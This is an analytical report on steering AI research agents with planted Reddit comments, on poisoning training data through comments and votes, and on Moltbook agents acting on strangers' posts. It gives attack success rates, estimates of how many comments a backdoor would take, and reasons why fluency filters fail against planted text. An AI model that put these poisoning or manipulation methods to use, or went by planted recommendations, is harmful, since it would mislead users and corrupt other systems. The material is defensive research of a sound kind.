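$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure})$$

For Co-STORM with one planted page, this is $0.606 \times 0.506 = 0.307$, or 30.7% of reports. The table gives the same calculation for each agent in three versions of the test.

| Where the planted text was | Agent | Exposure rate | Conditional mention rate | Share of all reports |
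|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippets of three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Full text of three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

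When it retrieved the planted page, STORM repeated the claim slightly less often than Co-STORM did, but it named the product in more reports overall. STORM retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with Co-STORM's 12 or 13. This wider search gave it more chances to find the planted page, even though reading more sources ought to dilute a bad one.

The agents also differ in how much of the retrieved text they keep. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its notes, and it cited the planted page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text.

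The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but in the results these figures are the conditional mention rates from the first test. Reading them as the share of all reports overestimates the effect.

Some claims were easier to plant than others. When the text recommended an invented roadside assistance company, STORM named it in every exposed run and Co-STORM in two thirds of its own. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30% of Co-STORM's exposed reports and none of STORM's. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model was more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown roadside assistance company. If so, developers could extend that scepticism to other subjects.

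### Full pages and shorter texts

The snippet test favours the attacker because the software always put the planted words into the snippet. A real search engine selects which words to show and could easily leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. The three agents rely on snippets for Reddit because the site blocks their simple requests for full pages. Commercial agents with their own crawlers may read the whole thread.

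In the full-page test, the researchers took complete Reddit threads from an archive, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words at the end, the least favourable position for an attacker. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but they still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs where they were exposed to it.

Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the one-page snippet test and find only modest declines. The three-page snippet test is a fairer comparison, since an agent that finds a claim on several pages has more reason to repeat it. Against that test, the conditional mention rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points for each agent, even though the planted text was ten times as long. Genuine comments therefore weaken the effect of a planted one, but not enough to make it harmless.

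To find out how little text was enough, the researchers shortened the passage on the Xfinity topic in steps from 131 words to eight. At eight words, Co-STORM named the invented service in 15% of exposed runs and STORM in 43%. At about 21 words, the figures were 100% and 89%, and longer texts did no better. OmniThink's rate varied between 25% and 50% without a clear pattern. All these figures are rough, since Co-STORM scored 72% with 13 planted words in this test but only 41% in the main test with the same topic and text length.

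In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said that these systems tend to treat a text's resemblance to the question as a sign of accuracy, so a short comment that echoes the question can be very convincing. Zhang added that the models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as a government website. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiments did not test either one separately.

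### An invented compound in answers about supplements

In a later experiment, the researchers collected 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements and put them to Co-STORM. Most were about whether to take a compound with little good evidence behind it. The planted snippet was written as if by a user who had found the compound disappointing and felt better after switching to a different compound that the researchers had invented.

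The text reached the agent for 99 of the 460 questions, and 46 reports named the invented compound. That is 46.5% of the 99 cases (the conditional mention rate) and 10% of all reports. The mentions vary in strength. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the report says that some users switched to the invented compound for better results. A reader might take this as a recommendation, but it is also a fair summary of the planted comment.

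In the main test, questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight had produced almost no exposures, but the 460 questions concerned more obscure substances. Official sources contain little information about an unapproved peptide (a short chain of amino acids, which some companies sell for injection), so a search is more likely to return users' anecdotes. An agent therefore relies most on anonymous advice when answering questions about substances for which a mistake could do the most physical harm.

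### Blocking Reddit and other defences

Zhang and colleagues made Co-STORM ignore eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and ran the 176 questions again. Text planted on those sites could no longer reach the agent. The reports' average quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking the sites harms quality.

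One reading is that blocking the sites has almost no downside. The researchers call the measured changes small, and a developer who saw only these numbers would probably block the sites.

They argue, however, that the score is insensitive to what blocking removes. A language model marked the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and such marks mainly reflect how well the writing model organises its material. Suppose Ana asks an agent how to cross the river while the bridge is shut, and only commuters' posts mention that the last ferry often leaves early. A report based on the official timetable could be just as well organised and still leave her stranded. Blocking also reduced the average number of citations per report from 14.9 to 12.9, because Co-STORM did not look for replacements.

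This argument is plausible, but it only explains how the experiment could have missed a loss of quality. Showing that quality fell would require people who know the topics to judge whether the advice got worse. For now, the evidence supports blocking the sites on medical and financial questions, where bad advice can do serious harm, but doesn't settle whether to block them on questions about brunch. The list of eight sites also has gaps, since several of the sample reports cite Xfinity's customer forum, which was not on it.

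The second defence was a filter for odd-looking text. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Some older attacks used near-gibberish that a computer had optimised to mislead a model, which has very high perplexity. The planted recommendations were fluent advertising prose. When the researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones, the planted snippets had lower perplexity on average. In a random pair of one planted and one genuine snippet, the planted one was more fluent about two times in three. A filter that discards the least fluent text would therefore remove real people's slang and typing errors and keep the advertisement. Discarding the most fluent text instead would work only somewhat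 better than chance, and would penalise people who write carefully.

A language model could instead read each snippet and judge whether it looks like manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-generated snippets would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every retrieved page would add 33–61%. Their results rule out fluency filters that need little compute, but the paper reports no test of how accurate this more compute-intensive check would be.

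Filters against prompt injection would not help, because the planted sentences contain no instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for stock phrases that tell an AI system to disregard its instructions. It confirmed 12,075 cases, of which only 1.8% were in comments or other contributions by users. Site operators had written most of the rest. When 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing such commands, they obeyed at most 8% of the time. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison with the 38–51% at Cornell Tech, but a lower rate for explicit commands makes sense, because developers train models to resist commands in web pages, whereas research agents are meant to pass on what their sources recommend.

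The last defence examined finished reports. The researchers compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. That is a weak baseline, since reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, and comparing two clean reports on the same question would give a better one. Overall similarity is still a poor way to detect this manipulation, because changing one sentence in a long report barely affects it. Checking individual names might work better. The planted comment was the only recommendation for Sol Azteca, so an agent that looked for a second, independent source would have found none.

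### An older model and closed products

GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, wrote all the reports. The study therefore can't show whether newer models are better at noticing that a product is mentioned nowhere else online, or whether they repeat well-phrased advice just as readily.

The researchers also gave their imaginary attacker good information. They chose the target pages by watching which ones each agent retrieved, while a real marketer would have to guess from ordinary Google searches. The model that wrote the planted texts had seen at least 80% of the questions on each topic.

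404 Media presented the study as showing how easily someone could manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For commercial products, Zhang and colleagues measured only which sources the reports cited, not the mention rate, because testing further would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times. For OpenAI's Deep Research, the share was 0.4%, or three of 748 citations. On these figures, Gemini looks much more open to this kind of steering than OpenAI's product, though the true exposure may be higher because an agent can read a page without citing it.

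Nor did the researchers test whether a planted comment would survive. Moderators might delete it, or the search engine might take weeks to index it. If $s$ is the chance that the comment is online and in the text that the agent receives when it opens the page, the share of Co-STORM reports naming the product falls to

$$s \times 0.606 \times 0.506$$

If $s$ is one half, that is about 15%. In practice, $s$ depends on Reddit and its volunteer moderators, who by 2026 were dealing with real campaigns.

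### Companies that post for chatbots

Marketers have long tried to get their clients mentioned on Reddit. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, a service that promotes products there, and other attempts to use AI and bought accounts to rank highly in Google's results. Companies have since begun trying to influence chatbots' answers too, a practice called *generative engine optimisation* or *AI-engine optimisation*.

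Reddit attracts this work because AI companies pay for its content. Google agreed in February 2024 to pay $60 million a year, and Columbia Journalism Review puts a later deal with OpenAI at around $70 million a year. By October 2025 Reddit was appearing in 5.5% of Google's AI search summaries, more than any other source, according to figures in Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Some companies, including Sonos, Spotify and Wayfair, responded by openly joining discussions to answer customers or correct mistakes.

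Others seem to have been less open. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced that they would restrict posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators accused companies selling these products of using the forum to get into chatbots' answers.

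PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) relays a moderator's description of the method. Someone asks a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, and many genuine members reply with their opinions. Accounts working for a marketing agency then mention a brand in the thread. These accounts often have a history of posts on unrelated subjects, and some belong to real people whom the brand pays. A moderator reading any one of these comments would see a member recommending something that worked for them.

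In another case, a user asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After people had replied, the user added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. A moderator told 404 Media that the moderators suspected the app's makers were behind the post and removed the thread.

The moderators inferred the purpose of these posts from patterns. They have not published a chatbot answer that changed because of the posts, and a hidden advertisement in a busy forum could be meant for its human readers. The marketing industry's statements are better evidence of intent. The firm RedRover advertises a service that publishes Reddit posts to place clients in AI answers.

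Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM does similar work, said that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day, and that Reddit later removed some of those posts. Her response was to keep publishing new material, according to *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. She sells the service, so she has a reason to say that it works.

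Reddit disputes such promises. Its spokesperson told AdExchanger that there was "no guarantee" that Reddit content would get into a model's answers, and questioned the legitimacy of anyone offering one. The spokesperson is right that there is no guarantee, and the exposure rates in the Cornell Tech study support this. But a company that can post cheaply and often can benefit even if only some of its posts get into answers.

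### How Reddit and its moderators responded

The moderators of r/biohackers now confine discussion of peptides and hormone therapy to weekly threads, because they can watch a few long threads more easily than hundreds of separate posts. They worried about punishing people who had posted in good faith, and about the teenagers who come to the forum for advice on growing taller. The rule does not affect older threads, which chatbots can still retrieve.

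Zhang and colleagues write that the community changed its rules after publicity about their research, but the dates make this doubtful. The article they cite appeared on 3 June and reports a decision from the week before, while 404 Media's article on the study did not come out until 15 June. The moderators gave the spam as their reason. Their decision is therefore better understood as independent evidence that such campaigns were already a problem.

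Zhang told 404 Media that moderators have limited options, because people recommend restaurants on Reddit all the time and a moderator can't forbid a recommendation just because it might influence a language model. He thinks it is mainly up to AI companies to solve the problem, since repeating nonsense hurts their products.

Reddit has more information than its volunteers, including when someone created an account and how groups of accounts behave. On 6 July 2026 it announced that it was using language models to find coordinated activity, and that its systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit was cancelling nearly two million false votes a day, and that it requires suspicious accounts that appear automated to prove that a person runs them. Bloomberg reports that users saw 20% less spam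 than in the same quarter a year earlier, while Engadget gives the comparison as the previous three months.

All these figures come from Reddit and cover every kind of spam. They don't show how much spam the company missed, and it would be most likely to miss posts like a well-written recommendation from an established account. Volunteer moderators still made just over 52% of removals in the second half of 2025. Reddit had made part of their job harder by letting users hide their posting history. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* notes that moderators had seen networks of bots use this setting to avoid detection.

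Google also responded, mainly by rewording its spam policies, which now class attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it clarified existing rules without adding new ones.

A marketing experiment gives some idea of how long planted content lasts. OtterlyAI, a company that tracks chatbots' citations for its clients, built four Reddit communities, filled them with 240 posts, and used bots to vote and comment. Tousseyn (2026) reports in *Reddit GEO in 2026* that chatbots cited the communities often during the 60-day experiment. Reddit banned all four around 22 June for manipulating content. The citations then declined gradually and stopped around 8 August. If this is right, chatbots can keep citing a post for weeks after it is removed, perhaps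 because they work from stored copies.

The company's account needs some caution because the company sells services in this field, and the same page gives the number of citations as 474 in one place and 3,740 in another. The communities were much cruder than a single comment in a real discussion, so Reddit probably found them more easily.

The date the citations stopped suggests a different influence on exposure. According to Tousseyn's figures, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States began falling on 8 August, eventually dropping from 4.01% to 0.44%, which he links to a ChatGPT update. A drop that large would have reduced the reach of both planted and sincere comments, even if moderators removed nothing.

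## Public comments that enter training data

Even if ChatGPT stops citing a planted comment, a model already trained on it can still repeat the comment's claim. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the model doesn't need to search for the comment.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. Someone who posts public comments can attempt only data poisoning, and can't see which pages a developer will collect or how it will filter them.

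### From a comment box to a training set

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, most of it from the web, in a stage called *pretraining*. Many of them start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted comment gets from one of those pages into a training set. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

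$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

The result is about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They also took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran a program that separates a page's text from its menus and other clutter. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

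Three filtering steps used to build Dolma 3, an openly published training set, together kept 5.5% of the pages. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8%. A test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the remainder.

Graf and colleagues set up their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and posted nothing on real websites. They confirmed that automated tools could post to these copies without an account and that the posted text remained after extraction.

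These filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page it is on. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted comments to get them past the filters, their survival did not improve significantly. The filters also do not check facts, and one comment that passed claimed that there is no gravity in Australia.

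Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure assumes that someone comments on every page in the crawl that allows it, and a real campaign would reach only a small part of those pages.

Advertisements were a much poorer route into training data. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. When they loaded 10,000 pages fully, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. The video advertisements on X were different because Grok could read their "From:" field directly when it answered a question.

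### How many comments a backdoor would take

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual string of characters. The model otherwise behaves normally, so standard tests can easily miss the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents it takes to create a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean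 text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Dividing 250 by the inclusion rate gives the number of pages an attacker would have to try:

$$\frac{250}{0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 190{,}000$$

Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. It is actually less work than it sounds, because the rate covers all crawled pages and 96.6% of them have no comments. Someone who skipped those pages would need only

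$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

comments. Choosing well-written English pages would lower the number further.

Other factors make it harder to get comments into training data. By the paper's count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The estimate also leaves out moderators, spam filters that don't show in a page's code, and the chance that the crawler doesn't return after the comment is posted.

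The documents in the backdoor experiment were also much longer than comments. They averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment is about 50. If the effect depends on the total amount of planted text, matching 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 comments in the training set, which would require posting more than 200,000. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments would be enough.

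Gibberish would also be less likely to reach the model than the fluent questions and answers that Graf and colleagues planted, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. In a test of this step, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, whereas claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. The figure of 190,000 combines results from two experiments that used different kinds of text, so it is only a rough estimate of the effort needed for an attack that nobody carried out.

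### Why an opinion is harder to plant

An invented trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so a model learns about it only from the planted documents. Planted comments about a car maker such as Citroën would be mixed in with all the genuine text about the company, so 250 of them may not be enough to change what a model says about it.

Suppose a training set contains $k$ planted passages and $m$ genuine ones on the same subject. The planted share of that subject is

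$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

For an invented trigger, $m$ is zero and planted passages make up 100% of the total, however large the rest of the training set grows. If there are 100,000 genuine passages about Citroën, 250 planted ones make up about 0.25%. A model doesn't form its answers by counting passages, so the formula is only an illustration. But it suggests why adding more clean text would do little to weaken a backdoor but could dilute a planted opinion. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of backdoors, and leave open whether planting more complex behaviour requires more documents.

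The same reasoning is worrying for people and businesses mentioned on few web pages. If a dozen comments accuse Ana of stealing from the bridge repair fund, those comments could be most of what a model reads about her. Neither study tested this. Graf and colleagues raise a related concern about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text.

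### Teaching small models to prefer a brand

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments can shift a model's opinion by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added passages to the training data that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. These passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

The researchers then gave each model pairs of statements it had not seen in training, identical except that the two names were swapped. They counted the model as preferring Citroën if

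$$P(\text{statement favouring Citroën}) > P(\text{same statement favouring Renault})$$

Models trained without planted text chose the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time.

They repeated the test after *instruction tuning*, a second stage of training on example conversations that turns a program for continuing text into one that answers questions. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted passages moved the preference, compared with a clean model of the same size.

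| Parameters | 0.001% planted: before tuning | After | Kept | 0.1% planted: before tuning | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

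At the highest dose, every model shifted by about 20 points before tuning. After tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of that shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The pattern is less clear at the lowest dose, where the largest model kept about 20% of its shift. The remaining shifts in the larger models are only one to three points, which could easily be noise with 20 test pairs for each pair of companies.

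The passages behind these figures had labels marking them as dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Graf and colleagues also tried a version without labels that looks much more like an ordinary comment and that a moderator would be less likely to notice. Before tuning, it worked almost as well as the labelled version. After the models were tuned to answer questions, it had no visible effect on the larger ones, with shifts of 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest.

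These results also took far more than 250 passages. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% was roughly 10,000 passages the length of a comment. For the smallest model, the same share was about 500. This difference may be why the lowest dose moved the largest model by 11 points before tuning and the smallest by only three. That would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, but the models also differed in size, so the test can't separate the effect of model size from that of the number of passages.

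### What this says about the largest models

Commercial models train on much more text than the models in the brand experiment. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, reports more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 190 times as much as the largest model in the experiment was trained on.

How hard it would be to shift such a model's opinion depends on whether the number of planted passages matters or their share of the training data. If the share matters, an attacker would need about 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens, or roughly two million comments in the training set. At the survival rate for pages that take comments, that would mean posting about 50 million. If the number matters, the 10,000 or so passages that moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model might be enough, which would mean posting roughly 260,000. Spammers could plausibly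 post 260,000 comments, but 50 million would take a very large campaign that would be hard to hide. The experiments don't settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

The effect of tuning is also uncertain. In the brand tests, larger models kept less of the effect, and commercial developers tune their models much more heavily than the researchers did. This suggests that tuning would mostly remove planted opinions. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived later training better in large models than in small ones, although those backdoors were added after pretraining. In their own tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, but they did not check whether any would survive realistic tuning.

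Preferring one prepared sentence to another is also very different from giving advice. A model can give a sentence praising Citroën a slightly higher probability and still tell a customer that both makes are fine. Neither study shows a commercial model giving different answers because of planted comments. The evidence that a comment can steer a finished model through training is weak compared with the evidence from the research agents, which named an invented restaurant after reading one sentence.

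### Platforms that train on their users' posts

A crawler has to collect a comment on a travel blog before it can enter training data. X already has its users' posts, so the first two probabilities in the estimate are not very informative about them. The remaining uncertainty is how the posts are filtered, which outsiders have little way to check. xAI is fighting a California law that requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. The case was before an appeals court in July 2026, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

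According to X's help page *About Grok*, X may pass posts, profiles, public live audio conversations, and what people write to Grok on X, along with Grok's answers, to xAI for training. Users can opt out, but if they rate a conversation with Grok thumbs up or thumbs down, X and xAI may still train on it.

Since 15 November 2024, X's privacy policy has also let outside "collaborators" train on user data unless the user opts out, as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune. *X ban using its content or API* (Vidonne, 2025) records a change to X's developer terms that forbids other companies from using X's content to train large general-purpose models.

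In 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court, the company agreed not to train Grok on EU users' public posts. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* described the commitment as permanent. In April 2025, however, the commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X's help page doesn't mention an exception for Europe.

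Meta also lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook among its training sources, and an extract from its privacy policy kept by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, includes comments. Meta planned to start using Europeans' public posts and comments on 27 May 2025 unless they opted out, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). In November 2025 the American fact-checking site PolitiFact told readers that they could not opt out if they posted publicly, and that Meta may also use information about people without an account if somebody else mentions them in a public post.

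Sadeddine and colleagues point out that Reddit's agreement with OpenAI explicitly permits OpenAI to use Reddit's content. A licence could make poisoning harder if Reddit told its customers which comments it had later removed as spam, since an old crawl doesn't contain that information.

Opting out protects privacy but does little to prevent poisoning. Someone who plants comments wants a developer to train on them, so they won't opt out. If many other users do, the planted comments become a slightly larger share of the remaining data.

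Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments from web pages before training, filter them separately from the main text, or compare two crawls of a page to see what visitors have added. Removing comments makes sense for a newspaper's website, where the article is usually the valuable part, but on X or Reddit it would leave almost nothing. A platform could instead use what it knows about its accounts to exclude posts by suspicious ones from the training data.

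### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Posts that nobody planted could also harm a model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four existing models, with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, extra training on posts from X. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. For the first, they used a language model to pick out sensational or superficial posts. For the second, they selected posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, regardless of content. For comparison, they selected posts of more than 100 tokens with 500 or fewer of these interactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. After training on one set, each model went through a short round of instruction tuning.

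The short, popular posts did more damage than the sensational ones. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly answered 77.2% of a set of hard school science questions when told to reason step by step. It scored 72.1% after training on the long, ignored posts and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones. It also got worse at finding information in long texts. Most of its wrong answers on the science questions came from skipping some or all of the reasoning, as one would expect after training on thousands of one-line posts.

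Both the length and the popularity of the posts contributed to the gap. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the gap on the science questions was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. They don't establish what about popular posts causes this.

The damage was hard to repair. Ten times as much instruction tuning still left the model 17.3 points below its original level on the science questions. Feedback from a stronger model reduced how often the model skipped its reasoning to roughly the normal level, but asking the damaged model to criticise its own answers made the errors worse. Xing and colleagues conclude that the model had lost some ability as well as picked up a terse style. That is reasonable, but the stronger model could also have supplied knowledge that the damaged one never had.

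The result is better read as a reason not to use likes and reposts as a sign that a post is good training material than as evidence that Grok is getting worse because xAI trains on X. The experiment trained finished models on nothing but posts for a while, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix posts with books, code and other web pages. Even a modest mixture helped in the experiment. When junk made up 20% of the posts, Llama 3 scored 71.2%, almost the same as with none. X does not say how xAI uses any engagement data it receives.

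### Votes that teach a model a falsehood

Ratings can also change a model, because many chatbots let users approve or reject answers, and developers use these votes to train the model towards answers people prefer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one user could plant a false fact this way. The user cannot write the model's answers, but can phrase questions so that the model sometimes gives the false answer, and then vote for that answer.

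The test used Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from the attacker. The falsehood concerned an imaginary animal. The model picked the false description in 5% of two-option questions before the training and in up to 65% afterwards.

Diluting the attacker's votes with ordinary ones did little to protect the model. In a test with false financial news, the model initially chose the false answer 34% of the time. With 100 votes from the attacker among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes couldn't cancel the attacker's because they were about other topics. A backdoor needs so few documents for a similar reason.

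The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the same dose, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 votes, only 16% of the answers contained the falsehood.

Insecure programming was easier to teach. With only 200 votes from the attacker, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

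The experiment used votes on a chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show that liking a false post on X would teach Grok the false claim. The thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under Grok's answers are closer to what was tested. A company could limit how much any one account's votes count, or check for accounts that keep approving the same unusual claim. Hillel and colleagues could not examine what protections commercial developers already have.

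## Moltbook, where agents read and act on each other's posts

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. An agent there can read a stranger's post and act on it within minutes, before any person has looked at it, whereas a planted comment may take months to affect a model through training, if it ever does. The forum opened on 28 January 2026 and became famous within days because its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion about lobsters.

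Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Meta did not say whether it would use Moltbook in a consumer product, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. The forum is still running. An October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than four million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

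### How an agent joins and what it can do

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's computer and messaging apps. The owner gives the agent Moltbook's *skill*, text files that explain in plain language how to use the site. The agent then registers an account and receives a key for posting, and the owner confirms the connection by posting on X.

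The skill also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's *heartbeat*, a task that the software repeats on a schedule. At each heartbeat the agent fetches a file of instructions, follows it, and downloads the newest posts. The default interval is 30 minutes according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report from the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents. Tenable, another security company, puts it at four hours. The instructions Zenity Labs quotes suggest checking the feed only every few hours, which may explain the difference.

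*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes what such an agent can do on its owner's machine. OpenClaw gives it ongoing access to local files and lets it install skills from outside sources and run commands. The file SOUL.md holds the personality and rules the owner has written, and MEMORY.md carries notes from one session to the next. A misleading post could lead one of these agents to run a stranger's program, whereas Grok would usually just give a wrong answer.

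### A link that agents followed

To test how many agents would act on a stranger's post, Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook with a link to its own harmless page and recorded the visits. Burt (2026) reported the results on 18 February in *Moltbook is Dangerous, but Scale Doesn't Match the Hype*.

Their first post, written by hand, got five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. A modified version got no votes or comments. Cryptocurrency spam was part of the problem, since it was filling the main forum and could push an ordinary post out of the 15 newest in less than a minute.

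The researchers therefore moved to an offline test. They saved a copy of the feed, replaced one post with their own, and showed the feed to agents running GPT-5.2 and two Claude models. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded more to posts that told a story or ended with an open question. The researchers then posted on the live site from several accounts, which also upvoted each other. These posts read like ordinary contributions to a discussion about how agents could coordinate. One received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers.

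In less than a week, the page had more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. A Zenity product page lists lower figures for the same campaign, over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests, possibly from an earlier count.

Internet addresses give only a rough count of agents, because one agent can change its address and several can share one. Zenity Labs says its map shows only agents, but doesn't explain how it excluded curious people or programs that check links automatically. In its conclusions it reports "hundreds" of active agents, fewer than the thousand in its summary. Even so, the campaign is the best evidence that an ordinary-looking post can direct many strangers' agents at once. Opening a link is a minor action that many owners would allow, so the campaign doesn't show how many of the agents would have handed over a password or installed a program.

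### Malicious posts and who wrote them

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that more than 39,500 accounts published in Moltbook's first seventeen days. A language model labeled each post benign or harmful, then sorted the harmful ones by type. People reviewed about 400 posts to check the labels, and a security specialist reviewed those the model had marked as malicious.

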